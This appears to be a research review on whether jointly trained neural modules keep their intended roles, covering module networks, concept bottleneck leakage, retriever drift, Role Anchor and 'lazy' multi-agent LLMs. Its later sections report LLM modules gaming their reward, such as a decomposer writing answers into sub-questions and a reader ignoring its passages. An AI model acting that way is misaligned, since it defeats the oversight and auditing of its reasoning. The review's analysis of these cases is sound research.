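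Over the first 50 million steps of training, the number of extra levels the agent solved when given time to wait also rose as the probes got better at reading the routes.

There is less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. It is mainly examples where a decoded route hit an obstacle and the agent replaced it with a longer one, or where the agent reassigned a box to a different target. The network's grid layout also suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

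Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC network for the dynamics in MuZero's world model in Sokoban, with one round of computation per step. Bush and colleagues report evidence that DRC agents plan even with only one round. Some of the planning in that version of MuZero could therefore have taken place inside the world model rather than in the part called the planner, although neither team tested this.

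## Do modules named for reasoning steps carry out those steps?

If a world model can do part of the planning, a module's name doesn't reliably show where a computation happens. Neural module networks are well suited to checking this, because each module is assigned one small task and people can write down what its output should be.

One example is the network that Subramanian and colleagues used to judge "All the dogs are black". It turns the sentence into a program with one module per operation:

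equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector first proposes boxes around objects in the picture. "Find" and "filter" give each box a probability of belonging in their output, and "count" turns the probabilities into a number. The statement is true if the two counts match. In versions for text, "find" distributes its probability over the words of a passage instead of scoring boxes.

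The modules usually receive supervision only on the final answer. Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module outputs what a person would expect from the program.

### Faithfulness in pictures

The faithfulness score for pictures is F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector's boxes don't always match the ones people drew, so even perfect modules would average only 0.89.

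The researchers tried three designs for "count". The most flexible receives the visual features of the boxes, so it can do some of the finding and filtering itself. The simplest only adds up the probabilities. The third also allows for overlapping boxes and low probabilities, but has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't receive the visual features.

They also tried two changes to the other modules. First, they hid the rest of the sentence from each module. A language encoder normally represents each word in context, so "car" in "red car" may already carry the meaning "red". The "find" module can then select only red cars, which leaves "filter" with nothing to do. Second, they pretrained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset with labelled boxes.

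| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding-up count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Overlap-aware count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Overlap-aware count, hidden context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Overlap-aware count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Overlap-aware count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. In one example, its "find" module produced meaningless probabilities for most boxes, yet its "count" module correctly returned three. The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate, and its modules still reached only about half of the attainable faithfulness score.

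The flexible version's F1 was only 0.11 because its precision and recall were rarely high on the same example. Averaged separately, both were 0.39, almost the same as for the overlap-aware version, so its modules weren't much worse at avoiding wrong boxes or at finding right ones.

Even the better "find" modules worked mainly on common objects. The average score was 0.71 for dogs, 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins. The modules seem to perform their role only on familiar inputs, although small objects are also harder to box accurately.

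### Faithfulness in text

For text, the score is an error, so lower is better:

error = −Σ log(probability that the module gives to each correct phrase)

Suppose the correct output is two phrases. A module that gives each phrase a probability of 50% has an error of 1.4, the lowest possible, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an error of 4.6.

With correct programs for some training questions but no labels for the modules' outputs, the modules' average faithfulness error was 11.2. The researchers then added automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. The error fell to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The unlabelled modules also became more faithful, with the error of "find" falling from 13.7 to 7.6.

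The choice of modules also mattered. One version included a module that could answer directly from the passage, without intermediate steps. Removing it reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Leaving out a needed module can also make another module do its step. Without a module that picks the largest number, a question about the longest touchdown forces "find" to pick out the longest one instead of finding them all. Networks without the sorting and comparison modules had an error of 8.4. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, which is true only in comparison with the supervised version's 6.5.

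Faithfulness doesn't guarantee better generalisation to new programs. In pictures, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. In text, the output labels raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when training covered "maximum" and "greater than" but the test required "minimum" and "less than", though this gain may come partly from the extra labels themselves.

Other module networks have failed when their modules were rearranged. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, describes one that failed on new kinds of questions about coloured shapes even when given the correct programs. A redesigned network that passed less information between modules succeeded on nearly all of them, but it differed in several other ways. The same review mentions a module that prepared the input for other modules instead of performing its intended function.

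Most of these modules never learned their intended roles. The pretrained modules, "find" and "filter", differ because they were trained for their roles before the main task. They could have drifted from those roles afterwards, but Subramanian and colleagues report scores only for the finished networks, which can't show whether this happened.

### Parsers that never see a correct parse

The correct output is less obvious for a parser than for "find". A parser groups the words of a sentence into phrases, usually as a tree. In "I saw the man with the telescope", grouping "with the telescope" with "the man" means the man had the telescope, while grouping it with "saw the man" means the speaker used it. A second network can then follow the tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into a representation of the whole sentence.

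In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) studied two latent parsers, which learn to parse only through training on a later task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. ST-Gumbel scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the highest-scoring pair, and repeats. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and decides at each step whether to take in another word or merge the last two phrases.

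The table gives the best task accuracy of five runs. Agreement is an F1 score out of 100, measured either against a standard parser's trees or between runs of the same system.

| Source of the trees | Task accuracy | Agreement with standard parses | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, trained on the task | 69.5% | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Counterpart trained to parse | 68.1% | 70.5 | 73.2 |
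| RL-SPINN, trained on the task | 67.3% | 18.8 | 92.7 |
| Counterpart trained to parse | 66.9% | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Random trees | 68.0% | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2% | 21.3 | 100 |
| No trees | 69.1% | – | – |

The two latent parsers, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, agreed with standard parses less often than random trees did, but ST-Gumbel had the highest task accuracy. RL-SPINN was very consistent only because it had learned to merge phrases whenever it could, which amounts to reading the sentence from left to right. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a parser has found a meaningful grammar.

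A parser may be useful even if its trees don't match a standard grammar. Linguists designed standard grammars to describe sentences, and Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, points out that such a grammar may not be the best structure for a particular task. When Williams and colleagues supplied trees from a standard parser, accuracy was 68.2%, the same as with balanced trees, so the right grammar evidently helped little here.

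ST-Gumbel's trees may also help because they are shallow, a reason unrelated to grammar. Each word goes through about four merges on average, compared with nearly six in the standard trees, and fewer merges may make it easier to preserve what each word contributes. Some of the parser's groupings were also sensible. For example, it joined a negation to the next word in about 67% of cases, compared with 34% for random trees. But it also produced phrases like "the students acted with", which have no clear meaning.

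ST-Gumbel's parser therefore never learned its intended role if that role was to recover standard grammar, but it may have succeeded if the role was to find any structure that helps with the task. It did better than its counterpart trained to parse. That advantage disappeared on this dataset when the researchers removed a component that gives the parser some context for each word, but it persisted on an older dataset.

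The networks that used random or balanced trees were trained with them, so these results don't show whether a trained ST-Gumbel model depends on its own trees. Replacing its trees with random ones after training would test that.

### Concepts between the picture and the label

The names in concept bottleneck models are even more explicit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into an encoder that predicts named concepts and a second module that predicts the label from those concepts alone. In one task, the concepts are ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and the label is the severity of arthritis. In another, they are 112 features of a bird, and the label is its species. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

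Unlike the networks prone to reasoning shortcuts, these models learn from labelled concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- **Separate:** the encoder learns the concepts, and the second module learns to predict labels from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, and the second module then learns from the encoder's predictions.
- **Joint:** both modules learn together from the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

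A model can predict concepts accurately and still not use them as intended. For example, an encoder might score a bone spur 0.8 in mild cases and 0.95 in severe ones. Both scores mean "bone spur present", but the second module can use the difference to infer severity. This is called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the label beyond the concept itself.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) looked for leakage by training ten X-ray models with only one concept each. The table shows these models' average error in predicting severity, next to Koh and colleagues' results for birds.

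| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | X-ray error, one concept | X-ray error, all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Second module given the true concepts | – | – | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single concept predicted severity far better than is possible from that concept's true value, and almost as well as a joint model with all ten concepts. The concept's score must have carried extra information. The bird results alone would give no reason to suspect this, because joint training had the lowest error there on both labels and concepts.

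Concept scores can carry unintended information about the label even under sequential training, where the encoder finishes learning before the label is used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They had a model classify handwritten digits as even or odd using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all 4s and 5s from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, so the second module should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time because some digits look more like a 4 or a 5 than others, and the scores reflect this.

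Joint training can pass more information through the concept layer. In another of their experiments, the label was whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. When those two match, they determine the label. When they differ, the label depends on the third concept, which is equally likely to be true or false, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. With a concept loss weight of 0.1 or less, the joint model exceeded 90%.

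Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), unrounded scores predicted labels that were unrelated to the concepts, while rounded scores did little better than chance. However, a large set of yes-or-no concepts can predict a label even if none of them means anything. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images by 100 random yes-or-no rules, and the results predicted with 78% accuracy whether a digit was even. Accurate label predictions are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

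### How much leaks in newer measurements?

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage directly. For each concept, they calculate

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much of that uncertainty the concept or score removes. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2.

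Separately trained models with yes-or-no concepts had leakage scores close to zero. Joint models leaked less as the weight of the concept loss increased, but never stopped leaking. Leakage was usually worse when important concepts were missing or when the second module was too simple for the task. The researchers didn't test sequential training and relied on Mahinpei and colleagues for it.

Two of their joint models show that perfect accuracy can hide leakage. Both predicted every concept and label correctly in pictures of simple 3D shapes, but one had a tenth of the other's concept loss weight. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, the model with the higher weight still predicted every label correctly, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. Its second module had learned to rely on the particular scores its encoder produced, so it couldn't use the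 correct values.

A concept score that also carries information about something else could be dangerous in medicine. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer's spread isn't one of the concepts, the model may encode it in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

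A leakage score of zero doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, but that model predicted the class label from the image instead of from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage differently, by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about any image, so if the model still predicts classes better than chance, information must be leaking.

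Leakage also varies between concepts in the same model. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that, in jointly trained models, concepts the encoder detected poorly leaked more information about the label than those it detected well.

### Is leakage always harmful?

Preventing leakage can make a model much less accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that separate training with yes-or-no concepts lowers performance because the two modules can't adapt to each other. Accuracy falls most when the concepts are incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that incomplete concepts are normal in practice.

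With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a separately trained model identified 48% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the first model. Its training included an extra loss that penalized wrong labels when it was given the true concepts, so correcting its concepts still improved its predictions. Corrections had little effect on some other leaky models.

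The second module also seemed to use the concepts much as the separately trained one did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two separately trained models shared 4.5 with each other, while a leaky model without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the separately trained one.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful concepts can coexist. But the accuracy gain comes from information that the 22 names don't describe, so someone who reads only the concepts will miss part of the reason for each prediction.

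### Lost meaning or added meaning?

Most leaky concepts keep their meaning. The encoder still detects bone spurs, but its score also carries other information. In sequential training, the encoder is fixed before the second module learns, so it can't have drifted. Instead, the second module uses the scores differently from how it was meant to.

Some concepts may never have had the intended meaning, even with separate training. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that most affected the "wing pattern" concept covered the whole bird, and that "leg colour" didn't depend mainly on the legs. They warn that their method for locating these parts may be unreliable. But the training data allows an encoder to infer concepts from the species, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. An encoder can recognise a crow from other features and report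 black wings without using the wings in the picture, and it would then be wrong about a white crow.

None of these experiments shows a concept losing a meaning it once had. A direct test would be to train the encoder on concepts alone, then continue with joint training, and measure leakage and concept accuracy at checkpoints throughout.

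## Do retrievers, readers and question splitters keep their roles when trained together?

In language-model pipelines, researchers have a better chance of seeing a module lose its role. The modules usually start from models that can already do the job, so researchers can test them before, during and after joint training.

### How a retriever learns from its reader

A retriever typically turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how well its list matches the question's. People can label relevant passages to train it, but labels are expensive, so many systems instead train the retriever on whether the reader gets the right answer. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked out what a retriever learns from this kind of training.

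If x is the question, y the right answer and z a passage, the system's probability of answering correctly is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|z, x), summed over all passages z

Here p(z|x) is the retriever's probability of choosing the passage, and p(y|z, x) is the reader's probability of giving the right answer after reading it. A training step pushes the passage's score up or down in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y|z, x) / p(y|x) − 1] · p(z|x)

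A passage's score rises if the reader does better with it than it does on average, and falls if the reader does worse. Suppose there are only three passages:

| Passage | Retriever's probability | Reader's chance of the right answer | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer in a dense table | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
| Gives the answer in a plain sentence | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.20 |
| Doesn't give the answer, but helps the reader recall it | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.02 |

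The reader's average chance is 0.36. Training lowers the score of the first passage, which a person would call relevant, and slightly raises that of the third, which doesn't answer the question. If the reader were good at tables, training would raise the first passage's score instead.

*OpenRAG* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives an example of the third kind of passage. The question was who plays Big Momma in the film *Big Momma's House*. The retrieved passage was about a song from the film and named no actor, but the reader correctly answered Martin Lawrence.

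Guu and colleagues trained their system partly by having it fill in words removed from sentences. When a sentence came from the collection the retriever searched, the most useful passage was the one containing the original sentence. If this had happened too often, the retriever would have learned to look only for identical text, so the researchers excluded those passages.

### Retrieval collapse

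If the reader is equally likely to give the right answer with every passage, the retriever learns nothing. Guu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle that can follow, in which an untrained retriever finds unrelated passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal for improving. They avoided this by first training the retriever on the simpler task of finding the document that a given sentence came from.

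A retriever can fail in this way even if it has already learned to find answers to factual questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained such a retriever together with a reader, without labels for which passages to retrieve. In early experiments on tasks such as writing stories, the retriever began to fetch the same passages for every input. The reader learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than the same language model without retrieval. The researchers suggest this happened because stories need fewer facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a less informative gradient. They report no scores from before the retriever failed, so it isn't clear whether retrieval had ever helped with stories.

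Fetching the same passages for different questions can also be sensible. In another of their tasks, the retriever could use only Wikipedia, which has no answer to some of the search-engine questions. The retriever learned to return the same set of passages for questions that retrieval was unlikely to help with, and this set may have served as a signal that there was nothing useful to read.

In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, joint training raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real Google searches, from 41.2% with a frozen retriever to 44.0% with a trained one. When the system checked claims against Wikipedia, in 71% of cases the trained retriever's top passage came from an article that people had marked as evidence. They don't report that figure for the frozen retriever, so we can't tell whether training made the retrieved passages more or less relevant.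 They also kept the passage embeddings fixed and trained only the question encoder, which limited how far the retriever could change.

### Relevant passages and useful ones

Recent measurements show how far usefulness to a reader can differ from relevance as a person judges it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness of a passage d to a language model L on a question q as

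u(d; L, q) = accuracy of L with d − accuracy of L without any passage

In tests of four models, only about half of the passages that people had marked as relevant were useful to a given model on two of the datasets. This is partly by definition, since a passage doesn't count as useful if the model already knows the answer. But the models also failed on some questions even with a relevant passage. The relevant passages that didn't help tended to be harder for the model to predict, which suggests that they were also harder for it to understand.

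The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions for two of the models.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Top 20 from a search | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Marked relevant by people | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Useful to this model | 80.3% | 82.2% |

The last row is an upper limit, since selecting those passages required knowing the right answers. Models did worse with passages chosen for their usefulness to another model than with passages people had marked as relevant. The definition of usefulness may again explain some of this. If model B can answer a question without any passage, no passage counts as useful to B, so B's selection contains nothing that could help model A with that question. Even so, passages people judge relevant seem to be a good second choice for every model, while a selection tailored to one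 model may not suit another.

### Do retrievers drift?

A retriever that learns from one reader could therefore return less relevant passages even as the answers improve. Zhou and Chen tested this by training a retriever with a frozen reader, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Roughly, a passage counted as a good example if the reader answered correctly with it, and a bad one otherwise. They measured how often the retriever's top passage contained the answer before and after training.

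| Starting retriever and test questions | Top passage contains answer, before | After | Reader correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General retriever, Natural Questions | 39.1% | 40.8% | 34.4% | 39.8% |
| General retriever, TriviaQA | 56.1% | 53.9% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Retriever trained on Natural Questions, same dataset | 49.5% | 47.1% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

In the last two rows, the retriever got slightly worse at finding answers while the system's accuracy rose, which fits the definition of role drift. But whether a passage contains the answer is a crude measure of its relevance. For example, one passage about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* counted as containing the year it was made, 1978, only because the passage mentioned an award the radio series had won that year.

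In a follow-up, Zhou and Chen's *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) paired the trained retriever with readers it hadn't been trained with. PubHealth is a set of health claims to label true or false.

| Reader | Natural Questions, before | After | PubHealth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, used in training | 42.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 45.2% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 65.2% |
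| Phi-3 mini | 44.1% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| Mistral Instruct | 43.9% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 46.7% |

What the retriever learned on Natural Questions helped every reader, but what it learned on PubHealth helped only the reader it was trained with. During PubHealth training, the benefit to other readers grew at first and then steadily declined, while the original system's accuracy kept rising. The retriever apparently learned something generally useful before it began to specialise in one reader.

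An example from *OpenRAG* suggests how a retriever could specialise to one reader. The claim was that a vaccine for breast and ovarian cancer had potential, and the passage was about a scientist who had worked on vaccines for prostate cancer and melanoma. After reading it, the reader gave "true" a probability of 0.116 and "false" 0.109, which was enough for the passage to count as a success. A retriever can learn to sway that reader's close decisions without finding better evidence.

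There is still little direct evidence that retrievers drift. The share of answer-containing passages fell by only about two points in two comparisons and rose in the third. Neither paper had people judge the passages' relevance before and after training, which would be a better test.

### A reader that stopped following its passages

The evidence of drift is stronger for modules that work alongside a retriever. Cao and colleagues studied a question-answering system in which one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes a search query for a frozen retriever, and a second copy answers from the retrieved passage. They used only yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. They fine-tuned the models on examples, then trained them for ten rounds with a reward for correct final answers. They ran the experiment three times and tested each system on 176 questions.

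Before the reward training, when the reader was given an edited passage, it gave the answer the passage supported 86% of the time. This share fell gradually during the training, to 54% according to the paper's text and 58.9% according to its table, perhaps because the two figures come from different checkpoints. Both are below the original model's 65.9% before any fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues' explanation is that the retriever sometimes supplies a wrong passage, so answering from memory is often safer, and training gradually strengthens that habit.

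The scores leave some doubt about how much the reader uses its memory. The paper gives 0.506 as the score of a reader that ignores its passages, which would fit one that guesses. But a reader that always remembered the original facts correctly would score zero on the edited passages, so a score of 0.54 could come from a reader that follows the passage 54% of the time and otherwise relies on an accurate memory. With unrelated passages, the trained reader answered 18.7% of questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the original model, so this test shows no increase in answering from memory.

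The system's final accuracy was also surprisingly low, at 0.447, when random guesses at yes-or-no questions should be right about half the time. The reader must often have answered neither yes nor no, probably because it was prompted to say when the passages don't support an answer. Some of the gain from training may come from the reader answering yes or no more often.

Joint training doesn't always weaken a reader's use of its passages. Lewis and colleagues replaced their system's 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2016 and tested each copy on 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. Accuracy was 68% to 70% when the copy matched the year in question and only 4% to 12% when it didn't, so the reader rarely relied on memory. That reader had only about 400 million parameters and probably remembered fewer facts than a larger model would. It was also trained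 on given answers instead of rewards for its own attempts.

### A question splitter that gave away answers

Cao and colleagues' other system has a question splitter, which they call a decomposer, and a solver. The decomposer is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that sees the question and its supporting passages. It is meant to write two to four simpler sub-questions that refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?" The solver, which has only half a billion parameters, answers the sub-questions in order. The questions come from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires several facts, and 200 were used for testing.

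The share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Unlike the reader's gradual drift, this change was abrupt: the share tripled in a single round after the fourth. It rose two- to fivefold in all three runs. Many proper sub-questions were too hard for the small solver, but it could easily copy an answer that was already in the text. The reward rose as soon as the decomposer began to include answers.

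In one example, the question is which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer correctly started with a sub-question about where Imperial, Texas, is, but its next sub-question was which counties are near "Pecos County, Texas". It had copied the first answer from the passages when it should have written "#1". The solver still had to find the neighbouring county. If the measure counts cases like this, some of the 0.60 comes from giving away an intermediate answer, not the final one.

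The decomposer ended up doing part of the solver's job, so the system lost some of the benefits of dividing the work. If the decomposer has already done the hard steps, a designer can't assign them to cheaper models or run them in parallel. An auditor also can't check the reasoning behind an answer that appears in a sub-question without the steps that produced it.

### Role Anchor

To limit drift, Cao and colleagues add a penalty called Role Anchor. It compares a module's predictions under two prompts, one that describes its role and a neutral one. For each possible next token v, the effect of the role prompt is

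u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

The method takes the five most likely tokens and subtracts their average effect from each, giving ū(v). The penalty is the average squared change in these values since before the reward training:

L = average of [ū_now(v) − ū_before(v)]²

The average covers the five tokens and every position in the text. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ · (sum of L over the modules)

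where λ sets the strength of the anchor.

Suppose a passage supports "no" and the only likely tokens are "yes" and "no". Before training, the reader gives "yes" a probability of 50% under the neutral prompt and 20% under the role prompt, so the role prompt divides the odds of "yes" by four. If training removes this difference, L rises from 0 to about 0.48. If training instead raises "yes" to 95% under the neutral prompt and 83% under the role prompt, L stays close to zero because the role prompt still divides the odds by about four.

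The anchor thus preserves the difference that the role prompt makes and leaves the module's overall behaviour free to change. Cao and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the module could still get better at its task. It also means that a reader could in principle come to ignore its passages under both prompts without any penalty. That didn't happen in their experiments:

| System and measure | Without anchor | With anchor |
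|---|---|---|
| Reader: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader: follows edited passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader: accuracy with unrelated passages | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Decomposer: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer: sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The anchor lowered the accuracy of the reader's system by about 7 points and that of the decomposer's system by about 25. Training raised the decomposer system's accuracy by 0.310 without the anchor and by 0.057 with it. Those averages imply that the anchor removed 82% of the gain. Cao and colleagues report 86% (with a spread of 19 points), apparently because they calculated the loss for each run before averaging.

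They also tried different anchor strengths. With a weak anchor, the reader's system reached an accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the unanchored system in that test. They suggest that weak anchoring can improve accuracy. But the unanchored system scored 0.447 in the main experiment, so the apparent improvement depends on the choice of baseline. With 176 questions, the standard error of a single run's accuracy is almost 4 points.

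### Does the anchor also block legitimate learning?

Cao and colleagues interpret the 86% as the share of the decomposer's gain that came from giving away answers. This assumes that the anchor prevents only that behaviour. If the anchor also prevents the decomposer from learning to write better sub-questions, the true share is smaller.

The researchers looked for evidence in how training changed the modules' parameters. They defined a drift direction by averaging the parameter changes from the rounds when the unanchored modules drifted most. Changes to the unanchored modules aligned with this direction, scoring 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader, while changes to the anchored modules scored close to zero. They conclude that the anchor redirects learning rather than simply suppressing it.

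This evidence is weak because the drift direction is an average of the unanchored changes, so those changes were bound to align with it. The direction also includes any legitimate learning from the same rounds. With the anchor, the decomposer's changes from one round to the next were almost as unrelated as random ones, but this would also happen if the decomposer had mostly stopped learning.

The prompts are better evidence that the anchor is selective, at least for the decomposer. The decomposer's neutral prompt already specifies sub-questions with numbered references. Its role prompt mainly adds examples and an instruction not to write in answers from the passages, so the anchor targets that behaviour fairly precisely. The reader's neutral prompt specifies only a concise answer. If the reader learned to use passages better under its role prompt alone, its behaviour under the two prompts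 would differ more, and the anchor would penalise the improvement.

A more direct test would be to replace the answers in the unanchored decomposer's sub-questions with numbered references and measure how much accuracy falls. Another would be to penalise only sub-questions that contain an answer, then compare the accuracy with Role Anchor's.

The size of the loss also depends on the solver. Cao and colleagues chose a very weak one, partly because real systems often pair a capable planner with a cheaper worker, and partly to make drift more likely. A stronger solver would answer more of the proper sub-questions, so the decomposer would gain less by giving away answers. All the models were small by current standards, and it is hard to predict how larger ones would behave. A larger reader remembers more facts, so answering from memory would work more often, but it may also follow its role prompt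 more reliably.

Role Anchor, one of several ways to keep a module in its role, requires access to the module's weights and token probabilities. It added about a fifth to training time.

### Lazy agents

Cao and colleagues' decomposer took over work from a much weaker solver, but a similar shift can happen between two equally capable agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an existing system that solves mathematics problems with two agents. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns and share weights, so only their prompts distinguish them. The reward depends on the final answer.

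After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing, or only copied or summarised the other agent's message. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, and the meta-thinking agent ended up doing nearly all of the task.

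Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% for the untrained pair and 74.4% for the trained one, a difference of three problems out of 500. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, so this also counts as role drift.

The researchers trace the problem to the training loss, a version of GRPO for conversations with several turns. It divides each turn's contribution by the total number of turns, T:

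contribution of one attempt = (1/T) · Σ (contribution of turn t), for t = 1 to T

Dividing by the number of turns is meant to stop long attempts from dominating, but it can favour short ones. Suppose two attempts share the same beginning and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. If the turns are otherwise similar, training reinforces the choice that led to the short attempt three times as strongly as the choice that led to the long one. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the division favoured laziness.

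The argument works only for successful attempts. The formula also gives short failures more weight than long ones, so training discourages them more, although the paper states that the loss penalises them less. Whether the loss favours short attempts overall therefore depends on how often they succeed.

The remedy has three parts:

- The researchers remove the division by T.
- They add a reward for influence, which they average over similar messages from different attempts so that it depends less on exact wording.
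- They let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. This earns a reward if ignoring the old work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer, or less confident in a wrong one.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, ReMA training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
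| One agent, ordinary GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With the remedy, both agents' influence grew during training. Since the reward now depended partly on influence, the growth doesn't prove that each agent was doing its assigned job. A reasoning agent could also gain influence by taking over the planning, or by misleading its partner.

Each part of the remedy seems to help. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 62.5% to 55.0% when the division by T was put back, to 52.5% without the influence reward, and to 57.5% without restarts. These differences are only two to four problems, but the losses followed the same order on a larger set of olympiad problems.

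Here, making both agents contribute raised accuracy, whereas Role Anchor lowered it. The incentives differed. Cao and colleagues' decomposer could earn more reward by doing the weak solver's work. In ReMA, the same model played both parts, so moving work from one agent to the other did not give it to a more capable model. The loss favoured the shift for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers.

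## What keeps a module in its role, and at what cost?

Role Anchor penalises changes in a module's behaviour. Other remedies restrict the connections between modules, the signals that train them or the states inside them. The simplest relies only on the connections and needs no labels or extra loss.

### Is a modular design enough?

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether structural modularity (many connections within modules and few between them) produces functional specialisation (modules doing different jobs). Their network had two modules of 100 neurons, each of which received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether it was odd or even, a single bit.

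To measure specialisation, they froze the trained network and retrained only a small output layer to read each digit from each module. If this layer reads the module's own digit with accuracy A and the other digit with accuracy B, the module's specialisation is

(A − B) / (A + B)

A module that scores 90% on its own digit and 10% on the other gets a specialisation score of 0.8, and one that reads both equally well gets 0. By this measure, specialisation began to rise only when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between its modules, or 100 out of 10,000 in each direction. A measure based on the modules' activity gave the same threshold, while a third measure rose more gradually. A network with about 18% of the possible connections counts as highly modular by a standard structural measure, but its modules could still show almost no specialisation.

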